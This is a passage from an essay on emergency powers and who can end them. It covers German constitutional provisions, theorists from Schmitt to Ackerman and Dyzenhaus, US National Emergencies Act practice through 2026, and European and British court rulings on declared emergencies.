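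The amendments do not deal with a parliament that cannot govern, which was the problem in July 1930. *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* treats this as a separate kind of disruption, one that comes from within the state's own institutions. The Basic Law had covered part of this problem since 1949. Under Article 81, a chancellor without a majority can enact bills the Bundestag has rejected if the Bundesrat consents, but only for six months and only once in his term, whereas Brüning governed by decree for almost two years.

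The rules for ending the state of defence also have weaknesses. It has no time limit, so it continues until the two chambers vote to end it. The opposition's votes are usually needed to reach two-thirds at the start, but a governing majority can then refuse to end it, and the opposition has no way to withdraw its consent. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman later proposed closing this gap by requiring a larger majority for each successive extension.

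Article 115h also creates an odd incentive. If the Bundestag's term would expire during a state of defence, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends. The same applies to the state parliaments and the constitutional judges, while the federal president gets nine months. There is a good reason for this, since it may be impossible to hold an election under bombardment. But deputies who expect to lose their seats can keep them longer by leaving the state of defence in place. Members of the state parliaments have the same incentive, and the state governments represented in the Bundesrat depend on those parliaments. Friedrich and Hayek wanted the body that ends an emergency to gain by ending it, but under Article 115h its members may lose their seats.

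Neither West Germany nor reunited Germany has ever declared a state of defence, so the only evidence of how these rules would work is their text.

### Whether the split only moves the sovereign

In 1922 Schmitt had dismissed mutual controls, arguing that they made the question of sovereignty less significant without removing it. A follower could make the same reply to Hayek and to the Basic Law. On this view, if the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have the final say on when a state of defence ends, the drafters have only transferred sovereignty to them.

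Calling the two chambers sovereign drops most of what Schmitt meant by the word, because his sovereign has unlimited authority. The chambers can start and stop the chancellor's powers, but they can't command a battalion, and they have a legal duty to end those powers when the attack is over. Whatever theorists call the chambers, a voter who worries about soldiers in the streets has reason to care about these limits.

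The reply is stronger when people disagree about whether the decision to end an emergency has been made, as they did over the Reichstag's vote against Papen's decree in September 1932. A chancellor could claim that too few deputies were present, or that the Bundesrat's consent was defective. The Basic Law assigns such disputes to the Constitutional Court. If the chancellor ignored the court as well, the outcome would depend on what officers did, as Friedrich said.

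This doesn't make the officers sovereign in any useful sense. There are thousands of them, they don't meet, and most would try to find out what the others were going to do. A dated public vote followed by a judgment helps them coordinate. Under self-certification there is no such event, so an officer who refuses an order can rely only on his own opinion that the danger has passed.

Capture is a more serious problem than Schmitt's reply, because a loyal majority can leave the emergency in force without breaking any rule. The two-thirds requirement doesn't help once the emergency has begun. The Bundesrat helps more, because state governments often belong to different parties from the federal one, but it can't end the emergency unless the Bundestag also votes to. A fixed time limit works better, because each time a loyal majority renews the powers, it has to defend the claim that the danger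 persists.

An honest assembly may also be misinformed. In a war, deputies get most of their information about the enemy from the chancellor, who commands the army. The Basic Law requires the government to report without delay when it uses certain emergency powers, such as taking command of state authorities, but deputies cannot learn from these reports whether the enemy has withdrawn. A time limit also helps with this problem, because a government that needs a renewal has a reason to produce its evidence, whereas under a right of revocation the deputies have to find the evidence themselves.

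Hayek's assembly might make the opposite mistake. It wants its ordinary powers back, so it may believe too readily that the danger has passed. That mistake does little harm if the assembly can restore the emergency powers overnight. But if they are that easy to restore, ending them achieves little, as the Reichstag learned when Hindenburg reissued a decree it had repealed. The Basic Law handles this better than Hayek's sketch, because a fresh declaration needs a two-thirds majority and only an actual armed attack can bring the powers back without a vote.

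That solution depends on the emergency being an armed attack, which is easy to recognise. Terrorism is harder to deal with this way, because the threat may never visibly end. *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* suggests that the law on fighting terrorism could be considered emergency law "incognito", since it raises the same dilemma under other names. If a parliament puts exceptional powers into an ordinary statute, nobody has to declare an emergency, so there is no declared emergency for the Bundestag or anyone else to end.

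## The dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 members of al Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days later and began to speak of a war on terrorism. His administration claimed the right to hold suspected members of al Qaeda as "enemy combatants", relying on the rule that an army may detain captured enemy fighters until the war ends.

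That rule assumes people can tell when a war is over. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, pointed out that wars between states end with a surrender, an armistice or a treaty. Al Qaeda had no government that could sign any of these. Even if the United States caught bin Laden, nobody would know whether his network had survived or whether its members had joined another. Ackerman argued that a war on terrorism would therefore be endless, and that the detentions might be too. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, disagreed with him about much else and thought the country really was at war with al Qaeda. But they too objected that a "war against terrorism" could never be ended, let alone won.

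The evidence about such a threat is also hard to interpret. A year without an attack may mean that the terrorists have given up or that the emergency powers have stopped them, so the government can cite it as a reason to keep the powers. If an attack succeeds, the government can say that it needs them more than ever.

After the attacks, legal scholars returned to Schmitt's question, some of them reluctantly. Ackerman wrote that liberals had to "rescue the concept" of emergency from fascist thinkers like Schmitt.

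### The exception as a normal way of governing

In *State of Exception*, first published in 2003, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued that governments had stopped treating emergency rule as a temporary departure from normal law. All the states that fought the world wars used emergency rule, and he argued that it then became the dominant way of governing. He warned that the traditional distinction between kinds of constitution, such as democracy and absolutism, might disappear.

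Agamben's main example was Bush's order of 13 November 2001, which authorised special military tribunals to try non-citizens suspected of terrorism. He thought it showed how law can bring a person under its power by being suspended. The Bush administration denied these suspects the rights of prisoners of war and of ordinary defendants while the military kept them in detention.

Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law to restore normal conditions and then declares that they have returned. Agamben kept the suspension but not the return to normal conditions. If he is right, the decision to end an emergency matters little, because a government can declare it over and go on using the same techniques.

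Some American evidence supports him. Gross (2003) recounts in *Chaos and Rules* that a Senate committee in the 1970s found the United States had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with almost 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force. Cole (2004) reports in *The Priority of Morality* that the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its anti-terrorism efforts by January 2004. Except for three enemy combatants, it held everyone detained inside the country under ordinary immigration and criminal law, so declaring the emergency over would not have freed them.

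Agamben's claim is so broad that no emergency's ending could count against it. In February 2020 he published "The Invention of an Epidemic", which treated Italy's first restrictions against Covid-19 as another case of the state of exception. The Italian government let its declared emergency lapse on 31 March 2022, after 26 months, and lifted most of the restrictions soon afterwards. A year later, in *The Two Faces of Power*, Agamben (2023) still wrote that we live in a state of exception, which he now called "not only anomic but also anarchic" ("anomic" means without law). No counterexample could count against Schmitt's definition of the exception either.

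Agamben's diagnosis also does not help anyone draft a law. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 150 days. Israel's parliament can renew one every year without limit, and the country has been under an official emergency since it was founded. Treating both as examples of the exception as normal government ignores this difference, which matters a good deal to a detainee.

### Renewal by rising majorities

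Ackerman denied that terrorists threatened the existence of the American state. They might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but they could not replace the government with one of their own. He argued that after an attack the country needed a short period of extraordinary powers, mainly detention without the usual grounds for suspicion, to prevent a second strike and calm a frightened public. He thought the greater danger was that politicians would use the panic to restrict liberty permanently.

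His solution, which he called the "supermajoritarian escalator", makes an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. The executive can act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not in session. The emergency then lapses unless the legislature approves it, and each extension needs a larger majority. This is how it would work in a chamber of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, if everyone voted:

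| Period | Share needed | Votes to continue | Votes to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 348 | 88 |

After six or seven months, the emergency would end even if 347 members voted to continue it. The government would therefore soon need its opponents' votes, and Ackerman expected this to make it use its powers more mildly from the start. He also thought that legislators who had already voted for the emergency twice could safely vote against extending it.

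Under this scheme Hindenburg could not have reissued the decree that the Reichstag repealed in July 1930. Once an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls in two-month steps, as gradually as it rose. A government that failed to get the 348 votes needed to extend an emergency would need 348 for a new declaration during the next two months, then 305, then 261. A simple majority would be enough again only after six months. Ackerman would also allow a declaration only after an actual attack.

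He also proposed a way to handle secret evidence. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and the government would have to give them complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an inquest with an opposition majority would publish its findings within a year.

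South Africa's constitution already had a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency by a simple majority for 21 days and then for up to three months, but every further extension needs the votes of 60 per cent of the National Assembly. Ackerman admired the idea but saw that the African National Congress, which had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, could renew an emergency by itself because it needed only 240 votes.

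Cole's best objection is to the last step of Ackerman's escalator, which would end the powers even if 79 per cent of legislators believed that the danger continued. Cole asks what happens if the other 21 per cent are in denial, which can be as irrational as panic. Ackerman had criticised Poland's fixed limit for ending an emergency regardless of real conditions, and Cole replies that the escalator does the same. As evidence that some threats last for decades, he cites Israel and the United Kingdom's thirty years of emergency law during its struggle with the Irish Republican Army.

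Ackerman had partly conceded this. He wrote that no legal design would hold up under attacks as frequent as those of the Palestinian uprising then under way, and he recommended his scheme for countries where attacks were occasional. The escalator measures how widely legislators agree, which is a good guide to danger only when agreement fades because the danger has faded. Agreement may also fade because legislators tire of a threat that persists, or last because they are still frightened after the threat has gone.

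It is hard to predict how an American Congress would behave. Ackerman counted 115 members of the House who had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80 per cent of a set of civil liberties votes, more than the 88 needed to block an extension at the last step. But six weeks after the attacks the House passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad expansion of police and surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66, enough to clear even the 80 per cent threshold. The scheme depends on the mood changing within a few months.

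A government might also avoid the votes. The PATRIOT Act let the attorney general detain foreign terrorism suspects, but required him to charge or release them within seven days. According to Cole, the attorney general had still never used this power more than two years later, because existing immigration law let him hold people for longer. Tribe and Gudridge add that much useful work against terrorism, such as sharing and translating information, never stops. They think the country might need narrow powers all the time, and that Ackerman instead offers broad ones for a few months.

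In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) replied that his critics had overlooked what presidents do when the law has only two categories, crime and war. After a large attack, he argued, most presidents will choose war, which has no end date, and judges will not stop them. A temporary emergency would give them a third option. This is a good argument for having such a category, but it doesn't show that a president who could call the struggle a war would choose an emergency that required a vote every two months.

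### Acting outside the law and answering for it

Gross, a law professor at Minnesota, shared Agamben's doubt that anyone can keep emergencies apart from normal life. In *Misguided Response*, a reply to Cole, Gross criticised the "assumption of separation", the belief that exceptional measures will stay confined to the crisis. People tolerate such measures because they expect them to end with the threat. Gross concluded that the law should not always make room for them, because when judges and legislators stretch the law to fit a crisis, it stays stretched afterwards.

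He proposed instead that officials who believe they must break the law to protect the public may do so, as long as they openly admit it. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the act or to make the official answer for it. For example, a parliament might pass a law forgiving the official, or a prosecutor might bring charges.

On this model there is no emergency power to end, because the law never changes. A police chief who searches a block of flats without a warrant on Monday and again on Friday has broken the law twice, and she can't be sure that the public will forgive either search. Gross relied on this uncertainty to make officials hesitate. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish the proposal from political realism, which would have a democracy in danger set legal niceties aside. An official who admits breaking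 a rule acknowledges that it still applies.

Ackerman feared that officials who made a virtue of lawbreaking would whip up hysteria to win approval. A more basic problem is that Gross wants the public to judge afterwards, which may never be possible if the threat has no clear end. If a government holds a suspect for ten years, voters must either judge while they are still afraid or wait until the officials responsible have retired.

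Officials also have little reason to confess to breaking the law, because, as Ackerman remarks, "Lawyers are cheap", and a president can always find one to stretch the rules. In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. After *The New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, he defended it as lawful. In 2008 Congress gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped, in effect forgiving them, although the government never admitted breaking the law.

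### Justification to a reviewing body

David Dyzenhaus thought that Gross had conceded too much to Schmitt. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argued that government under law is a joint project of legislators, officials and judges, and that it can continue in an emergency if officials must justify what they do to someone able to reject their reasons. He was especially worried about "grey holes", where the legal limits on the government are so weak that it can do as it likes. He considered these worse than "black holes", where the law openly exempts the government, because grey holes make lawless conduct look legal.

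Dyzenhaus divides the question of when an emergency ends into smaller ones. A minister who wants to hold a suspect for another six months must show why detaining that person is still necessary. A reviewer can reject the claim without ruling that terrorism is over, and the same test applies whether the detention rests on an emergency decree or on immigration law. The design of the reviewing body matters because reviewers need to see secret evidence. One model that interested Dyzenhaus was Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal created in 1997, where security-cleared lawyers could examine secret material and argue on the suspect's behalf.

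The best objection is that reviewers may ask for reasons and then accept whatever they are given, much as Germany's High Court did in the Prussian case of 1932. In 2004 Britain's highest court condemned the detention of foreign terrorism suspects but let the government's claim of an emergency stand. Adrian Vermeule went further in his 2009 article "Our Schmittian Administrative Law", arguing that grey holes are unavoidable because American law is full of adjustable terms such as "reasonable" and "good cause", which judges apply more loosely when they are frightened or feel unqualified to judge.

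Vermeule is probably right about the first months after an attack. Later, however, reviewers have a record to check. If officials warned last year that releasing a group of suspects would lead to bombings, and a court released them anyway, judges can see whether any bombings followed. They can also notice that a ministry has submitted the same paragraph five years in a row. Whether they use this information depends on their confidence. A constitution can encourage that confidence by protecting their jobs, but can't supply it.

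### Politics instead of law

Eric Posner and Vermeule, both American law professors, thought the search for a legal way to end an emergency was largely futile. In a 2003 article, "Accommodating Emergencies", and two books, *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that judges and legislators know less than the executive about a fast-moving threat and respond more slowly. In the autumn of 2001, and again in the financial crisis of 2008, Congress gave the executive broad new powers within weeks.

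They concluded that politics still limits what presidents can do. A president needs voters, allies in Congress and cooperative officials, and loses their support if they stop believing him. He therefore has reasons to limit himself, for example by appointing members of the other party to important posts. On this view, the executive decides when an emergency is over, and gives up its emergency powers when keeping them would lose it too much support.

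Posner and Vermeule also disputed the common belief that emergency powers only accumulate. Cole, who opposes giving the executive such freedom, supplies some evidence for their view. Most of the foreign radicals detained in the mass arrests of 1919 and 1920 were held for less than a year, and the internment of Japanese Americans did not outlast the Second World War. Cole objects that the government locked up thousands of harmless people in these episodes, not that it kept the power for too long.

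But we can learn little from these cases about a threat with no clear end. After Japan surrendered, no president could plausibly claim to need the camps. A president fighting a hidden network can keep claiming to need his powers for as long as people believe him.

The argument from information also undermines its own conclusion. If judges know too little to decide whether the danger has passed, voters know even less, since a judge can at least order officials to show her the file. Posner and Vermeule could answer that voters assess the president's general record and trustworthiness, not the file. This is a reasonable account of elections, but a voter chooses a president for many reasons at once. The people harmed by emergency measures may also have no vote, like the 5,000 foreign nationals Cole counted.

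Later critics questioned the sharp line between law and politics. Richard Pildes, reviewing *The Executive Unbound* in 2012, argued that presidents suffer politically partly because people think they have broken the law. If so, a court ruling that an emergency is over can make continuing it more politically damaging, even if the court cannot enforce the ruling. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, in *The Bound Executive* (2021), surveyed responses to Covid-19 in more than a hundred countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national executives. A pandemic is an easier case for these bodies than terrorism, though, because they can see published hospital admissions but not al Qaeda's plans.

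### A government that says every year that the threat remains

Suppose an attack kills 200 people and the government begins to detain suspects without charge. No further attack follows, but every year for ten years it announces that the threat remains and that the proof is secret. The five positions differ most in what happens if nobody takes any action:

| Position | If nobody acts | Who sees the secret proof |
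|---|---|---|
| Agamben | Detention continues, perhaps under ordinary law | The government |
| Ackerman | The powers lapse at the next vote | Committees with an opposition majority |
| Gross | The detentions remain unlawful | The public, so far as officials disclose it |
| Dyzenhaus | The government must release anyone whose detention it has not justified | The reviewing body |
| Posner and Vermeule | The powers continue until the executive gives them up | The executive |

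Ackerman's scheme would probably end the declared emergency in its first year, since few legislatures would produce an 80 per cent majority every two months without a new attack. The government might then move the detention power into an ordinary statute, which would not need these repeated votes. Dyzenhaus's reviewers could still examine each detention under that statute, but they tend to defer to the government's general claim of danger, which Ackerman asks the legislature to judge. The two proposals address different problems, and a country could adopt both, although a government might still mislead the committee and the judges with the same false report.

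Gross's model works poorly in this example because the government claims to be acting lawfully and so never asks for forgiveness. Posner and Vermeule's remedy is to vote the government out. But the next government inherits the powers, and it would take the blame if it gave them up and an attack followed.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the emergency that President George W. Bush declared on 14 September 2001 expires each year unless the president renews it. Presidents of both parties have renewed it for more than twenty years. Congress could have voted to end it, but to renew it the president needs only to publish a notice and send it to Congress, and does not have to say what would count as the end of the threat.

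## What courts and parliaments did when asked to end an emergency, 1924 to 2026

Schmitt held that only the holder of exceptional powers can decide conclusively that conditions are normal again. If he was right, anyone else's attempt to end an emergency should fail whenever the holder wants it to continue. Landlords, deportees, senators and foreign governments have tried since 1924. Some succeeded, though judges have been much more willing to strike down a particular measure than to declare an emergency over.

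### Washington rents and the war with Germany

During the First World War the US government hired so many people that Washington ran short of housing. In 1919 Congress set up a commission that could cut rents there, and in 1921 the Supreme Court upheld the law as an emergency measure. Congress extended the law twice, the second time in May 1922, when it declared that the emergency still existed and kept the law in force until May 1924. In August 1922 the commission cut the rents in an apartment house called the Chastleton, and the owners sued, claiming that the emergency had ended.

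In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a declaration of emergency by Congress bound the courts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judges should respect what a legislature declares about present facts unless it contains "an obvious mistake", but that what it declares about the future "can be no more than prophecy". A law that depends on an emergency may therefore cease to operate when the emergency ends.

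Holmes noted that the government now needed far fewer employees and that an affidavit described a great deal of new building. The cost of living was still high, but he thought this alone could not justify the law. If the only question had been whether the law was in force that day, he wrote, the Court would have had to say that it had ceased to operate. But the case depended on conditions in 1922, so the Court sent it back to a trial judge to establish the facts.

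This is good evidence that someone other than the holder of a power can judge whether the reason for it still exists. But it was an easy case, because the law had only a month left to run and a ruling on the rents in one building carried no risk of a confrontation with soldiers.

The Court took a different approach after the Second World War. Kurt Lüdecke was a German who had joined the Nazi party, fallen out with it, escaped from a concentration camp and published a book in America, *I Knew Hitler*. The US government arrested him the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney general ordered his removal under the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which applies when there is a "declared war". Lüdecke argued that this power had ended with the fighting.

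In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled against Lüdecke by five votes to four. Another 530 people under removal orders had been waiting for the result. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a state of war can end by treaty, legislation or presidential proclamation, and that "its termination is a political act". Lüdecke's side pointed out that Germany no longer had a government able to sign a treaty. Frankfurter answered that if the Court drew its own conclusion from that, it would be doing the work of the political branches. The following year a federal appeals court, in *United States ex rel. Bejeuhr v. Shaughnessy*, also held that the war with Germany was not over. Congress and President Truman formally ended it in October 1951, more than six years after the surrender.

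The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Constitution allowed the rent law's interference with property only while a housing emergency actually existed, so the judges had to examine the facts. The 1798 act depended on a declared war, a formal status that can outlast the fighting. Frankfurter noted that Congress could have made a power expire on "a day certain" or at a defined event. If Congress ties the power to the existence of a war, the political branches decide when the war is over. He declined to say whether a court could ever find that a war "merely formally kept alive" had ended. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Court quoted Holmes's remark about obvious mistakes and accepted that judges may sometimes decide when hostilities ended, if there are clear criteria.

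Even *Ludecke* supports Schmitt less than it seems to. Frankfurter held that judges could not decide whether the war was over, but he did not leave that decision to the president alone, since Congress could also have ended the war by passing a law.

### How Congress lost its power to end an emergency alone

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set an annual expiry date for emergencies. It originally let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. That gave Congress roughly the power that the Reichstag had under Article 48. The act also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency.

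The Supreme Court upset this arrangement in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge by its own vote, as the immigration statute allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

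The concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act had the same defect, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators, whereas under Ackerman's escalator 88 representatives could eventually end one.

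The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, with entries up to June 2026, lists 91 declarations since 1979. At least 47 were still in force, because presidents had declared or renewed them within the preceding twelve months. Presidents had revoked 32, Congress had ended one, and one had expired. The status of the other ten is unclear, usually because the list records neither a renewal nor an ending.

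The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little 2025). The emergency over Iraq dates from 2003. President Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and presidents have kept renewing it.

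Most of these emergencies are limited, so their number does not show that the United States is in Schmitt's state of exception. A declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has written into particular statutes, most often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents use for sanctions. The emergency declared over Iran in 1979, for example, did not impose martial law. The long list does show that an annual deadline does little to end an emergency when the person who benefits from it also decides whether to renew it.

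The Brennan Center also records a case in which nobody enforced the renewal deadline. In 2018 President Trump renewed a second Iranian emergency, from 1995, about two months late. It had technically lapsed, but he continued it anyway.

For more than forty years neither chamber of Congress voted on ending any emergency, despite the duty to consider doing so every six months. The threat of a vote may have ended one emergency. On 8 September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to suspend a law on minimum wages for federal construction work. George Miller, a Democratic congressman, used the National Emergencies Act's fast procedure to force a vote. Before the vote took place, Bush announced that he would back down, and he revoked the emergency on 3 November.

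The votes began in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. These are the main ones:

| Emergency | Vote | For ending | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border | House, February 2019 | 245 | 182 |
| Southern border | Senate, March 2019 | 59 | 41 |
| Southern border | House, attempt to override the veto, March 2019 | 248 | 181 |
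| Covid-19 | House, February 2023 | 229 | 197 |
| Covid-19 | Senate, March 2023 | 68 | 23 |
| Canada (tariffs) | Senate, April 2025 | 51 | 48 |
| Brazil (tariffs) | Senate, October 2025 | 52 | 48 |
| Canada (tariffs) | Senate, October 2025 | 50 | 46 |
| Canada (tariffs) | House, February 2026 | 219 | 211 |

Majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end the border emergency, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. President Biden revoked it when he took office in January 2021. Trump declared a new one on the day he returned to office in 2025.

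The Covid-19 emergency is the only one that Congress ended. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it on 10 April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The House had passed it with about 60 votes fewer than it would have needed to override a veto.

The votes of 2025 and 2026 concerned emergencies that Trump declared to impose tariffs. He had justified the Canadian one by citing drug smuggling across the northern border. Monicken reported in *Inside Trade* that four Republicans joined all the Democrats in the first Senate vote against it, and that House Republicans had already blocked votes on similar resolutions. The act gives a committee fifteen calendar days to deal with such a resolution, and the House had adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days.

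In October 2025 the Senate voted against the Brazilian emergency, News From The States reported, and again against the Canadian one, according to an article that Senator Tim Kaine's office republished. It also voted against the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, Bloomberg Law reported. The votes had no legal effect while the House refused to take up the matter.

By February 2026 the Republican leaders could no longer keep their members united on the procedural votes, and the House passed its own resolution on Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations said the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, but expected Trump to veto it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told reporters that the president "will make sure they don't repeal his tariffs", according to Fortune (2026). The resolution received 219 votes in the House, 71 short of the 290 needed to override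 a veto if everyone voted.

American practice since 1985 therefore fits Schmitt's claim fairly well, because a president has so far always been able to continue an emergency against a majority in Congress. But presidents can do this because they can veto a resolution to end the emergency. The 1976 act originally had a different rule, and a constitution could have one too, as Weimar's did and West Germany's has since 1968.

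### Tariffs and troops in 2025 and 2026

American judges did more than Congress to restrain emergency powers in this period. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and "large and persistent" trade deficits, then put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The majority held that the power IEEPA gives a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include a power to tax.

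The Court did not consider whether there was an emergency. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and the American trade deficit was about fifty years old, so a judge could have questioned whether it qualified. The government argued that no court could review the president's declaration. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts cited this claim as a reason to doubt that Congress had meant to include tariffs, because on the government's reading a declaration would allow unlimited tariffs that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

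A lower court had come closer to reviewing the facts of the emergency. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled against the drug-related tariffs partly because they did not "deal with" the threat, as IEEPA requires. The judges reasoned that taxing lawful imports from Canada put pressure on its government but did not deal with smuggling. Even under this test, a court reviews the connection between the measure and the emergency, not the emergency itself.

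On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump signed an order ending the tariffs that relied on IEEPA. On 24 March 2026 he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. The Court had taken away the most important power, but the president could still use the emergency to support other measures under IEEPA.

Courts examined the facts more closely in the cases about troops. A federal statute lets the president take command of a state's National Guard, its part-time military force, if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump used it in June 2025 to send troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and later tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. The states' governors objected.

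In the Los Angeles case, Judge Charles Breyer found that there was no rebellion. An appeals court suspended his order within a week. It rejected the government's claim that judges could not review the president's decision, but held that they must accept the decision if it falls within a range of honest judgement. In Portland, Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, applied this lenient test and still ruled against the president. She compared his description of the city with police records, which showed small and mostly quiet protests in the weeks before his decision, and found the decision "untethered to the facts".

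The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court, which on 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, refused to let the deployment go ahead while the litigation continued. The justices read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular army. On that reading, the president must first have the legal authority to enforce the laws with the army, and the government had not shown that he had it. As in the tariff case two months later, the Court decided a question about the power without ruling on the judgement of danger.

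Trump kept extending the California deployment after the protests died down, and the government argued that once the first order was valid, no court could review the later ones. Breyer rejected that argument on 10 December and ordered the government to return control of the Guard to the governor. On 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities, but said troops might come back.

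A statute lets the president take over Washington's police in an emergency, but for no more than 30 days unless Congress passes a law extending the takeover. Trump took over the police on 11 August 2025, Congress did not extend the takeover, and it lapsed the next month. The National Guard troops he had sent to the city at the same time stayed because they were there under a different law with no such limit.

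These cases fit poorly with Schmitt's theory. Trial judges examined a president's claims of danger and found that the evidence did not support them, and he gave up the deployments. It helped that the statute's wording was fairly definite and that police logs recorded the relevant facts, such as how many people had gathered outside a building. But most of the rulings were provisional, and the Supreme Court never endorsed the judges' findings about the danger.

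### The European test for an emergency

The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 makes governments answer to a court outside their own country. Article 15 allows a state to derogate, or formally suspend some of its obligations, "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". It may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured. The government must tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, what measures it has taken and why, and must report again when the measures have ended.

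The European Court of Human Rights first applied this article in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, without trial for five months in 1957. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". It found that Ireland met this test because a secret army was operating from its territory and attacks had increased sharply since the autumn of 1956.

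The Court also considered who could end the detentions. The Irish parliament received regular reports and could cancel the government's proclamation at any time by resolution, and detainees could take their cases to a special commission. The Court cited these safeguards among its reasons for accepting that the detentions stayed within what the situation required. A government that lets others end its emergency therefore has a better chance of defending it in Strasbourg.

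Eight years later a Strasbourg body rejected a government's claim outright. On 21 April 1967 a group of colonels had seized power in Greece, saying that they were preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court. The Commission set out four requirements:

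- the danger must be actual or imminent;
- its effects must involve the whole nation;
- it must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life;
- ordinary measures must be plainly inadequate to deal with it.

The Commission heard witnesses and put the burden of proof on the Greek government. In November 1969 it concluded, by ten votes to five, that there had been no such emergency on the day of the coup. It did not think the evidence showed that a communist seizure of power was imminent.

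The Commission reached its judgement without the agreement of the Greek government, which had every reason to object. The finding isolated the colonels and gave their opponents an authoritative answer to their main excuse, but it did not remove them. They left the Council of Europe that December, withdrew from the convention, and stayed in power until July 1974, when their attempt to overthrow the president of Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion. The case is evidence against Schmitt's view of who can judge an emergency, but it mostly supports him on who can enforce the judgement.

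Lawyers usually cite it as the only case in which Strasbourg has denied that an emergency existed. In later cases, the Court has given governments a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for their own judgement, on that question. In 2001, in *Marshall v. United Kingdom*, the Court applied this margin to a claim that an emergency was over. The police in Northern Ireland had arrested Marshall in February 1998, during peace talks, and held him for a week without bringing him before a judge. He argued that the emergency Britain had notified in 1988 no longer existed. The Court dismissed his complaint, pointing to a series of killings in the weeks before his arrest. It was probably right about that winter, but it asked only whether the government's view was reasonable. Britain had withdrawn the derogation a few months before the decision.

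### The British detention cases

In November 2001 Britain gave notice of a new emergency because of al Qaeda. Parliament then let the home secretary detain foreign nationals whom he suspected of terrorism but could not deport, often because they faced torture at home. Nine detainees appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which ruled in December 2004.

The judges considered separately whether there was an emergency and whether the measure was needed. Lord Bingham had misgivings but accepted the government's view that there was an emergency, because he thought predicting what terrorists might do was a political judgement to which courts should give great weight. The judges accepted this without seeing the government's secret evidence, which it had chosen not to ask them to look at.

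Lord Hoffmann alone denied that there was an emergency. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but thought the nation would survive this as it had survived worse. In his view the real threat to its life came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

On the second question, seven of the nine judges ruled against the government, finding that the detentions were discriminatory and that the situation did not strictly require them. The home secretary himself said that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, yet he could not detain them. He also let foreign suspects go free if another country would take them, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. Lord Walker dissented, and Lord Hoffmann gave no view because he had already found that there was no emergency.

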